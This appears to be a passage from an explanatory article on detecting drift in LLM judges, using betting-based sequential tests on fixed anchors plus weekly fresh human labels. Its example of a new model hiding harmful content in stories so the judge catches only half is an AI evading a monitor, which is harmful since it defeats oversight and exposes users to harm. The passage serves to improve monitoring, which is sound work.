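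Li uses a method that resembles a gambler betting that the judge has changed. The gambler starts with one unit of money and decides how much to bet before seeing each new score. To bet that the judge has become harsher, the gambler multiplies the money after each re-scored anchor by

1 + bet × (usual gap − new gap),

where the gap is the judge's score minus the human label, on a suitable scale. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance of ever reaching 100 units to 1%, however often anyone looks.

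For the chatbot responses, Li ran ten of these bets, one in each direction on each of five scales such as helpfulness and correctness, and raised an alarm if any bet reached 100 units. The overall risk of a false alarm was therefore at most 10%, and there were two false alarms in 60 runs. A more traditional method, which Li tuned to have a similar risk, detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs.

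All of these methods monitor averages, which can hide changes in individual scores. When Flash replaced Pro, the average correctness score fell by only 0.008, but 30% of the responses received a different score. A team that uses individual scores, for instance to decide which transcripts to read, should compare the old and new scores for each anchor.

### New outputs that the judge misjudges

Fixed anchors can't reveal that an unchanged judge has started to make mistakes on new outputs. Li proves that a change in the product doesn't affect the anchors' gap. The anchors are therefore good at identifying a changed judge, but they provide no information about anything written since the team chose them.

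Suppose an anchor set contains 20 openly harmful responses, and a judge catches 18 of them. A new model then hides its harmful content in stories, and the judge catches only half of it. The judge will still catch 18 of the 20 anchors every week, so the weekly check won't reveal that its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 50% on the new model. Similarly, the unchanged judges that accepted more failed work from stronger coding agents could have passed every anchor check.

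The term "judge drift" can refer to two problems. Li uses it for a change in the judge, while *PromptOps* (2026) uses it for when a fixed judge comes to agree less with people as users, policies or the mix of cases change. A company that reports no judge drift should say which kind it looked for.

Anchors can also become outdated. If a team revises its rubric, the old human labels may no longer be right, and a judge that follows the new rubric will appear to have changed. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The method is also less sensitive to a change that affects only one topic, because it pools anchors from all topics.

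People have to label some new outputs to find out whether a judge is misjudging them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which a judge checks short texts that explain product recommendations, and people label about 300 new texts every week. The sample includes texts that the judge approved, sent back for revision or rejected, and is weighted towards newer products, where the researchers expect the most change. The researchers compare the judge and each human rater with the raters' majority verdict. If the judge does worse than the average rater by more than two standard deviations, they revise its rubric, and a person reviews the new version before it goes into use.

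If the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.4, a simple random sample of 300 would reliably detect an average error of about 0.065. Pooling four weeks of labels would lower that to about 0.03 if the average error stayed the same. But a team that tested at the 5% level every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it would need a stricter threshold or a method designed for repeated testing, such as one based on betting. If the team sampled new products more heavily, it would also have to weight the labels to estimate the judge's overall error.

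Running both checks helps locate the cause of a problem. If the fresh labels show more errors but results on the anchors haven't changed, the outputs have probably changed, and switching back to an earlier version of the judge is unlikely to help.
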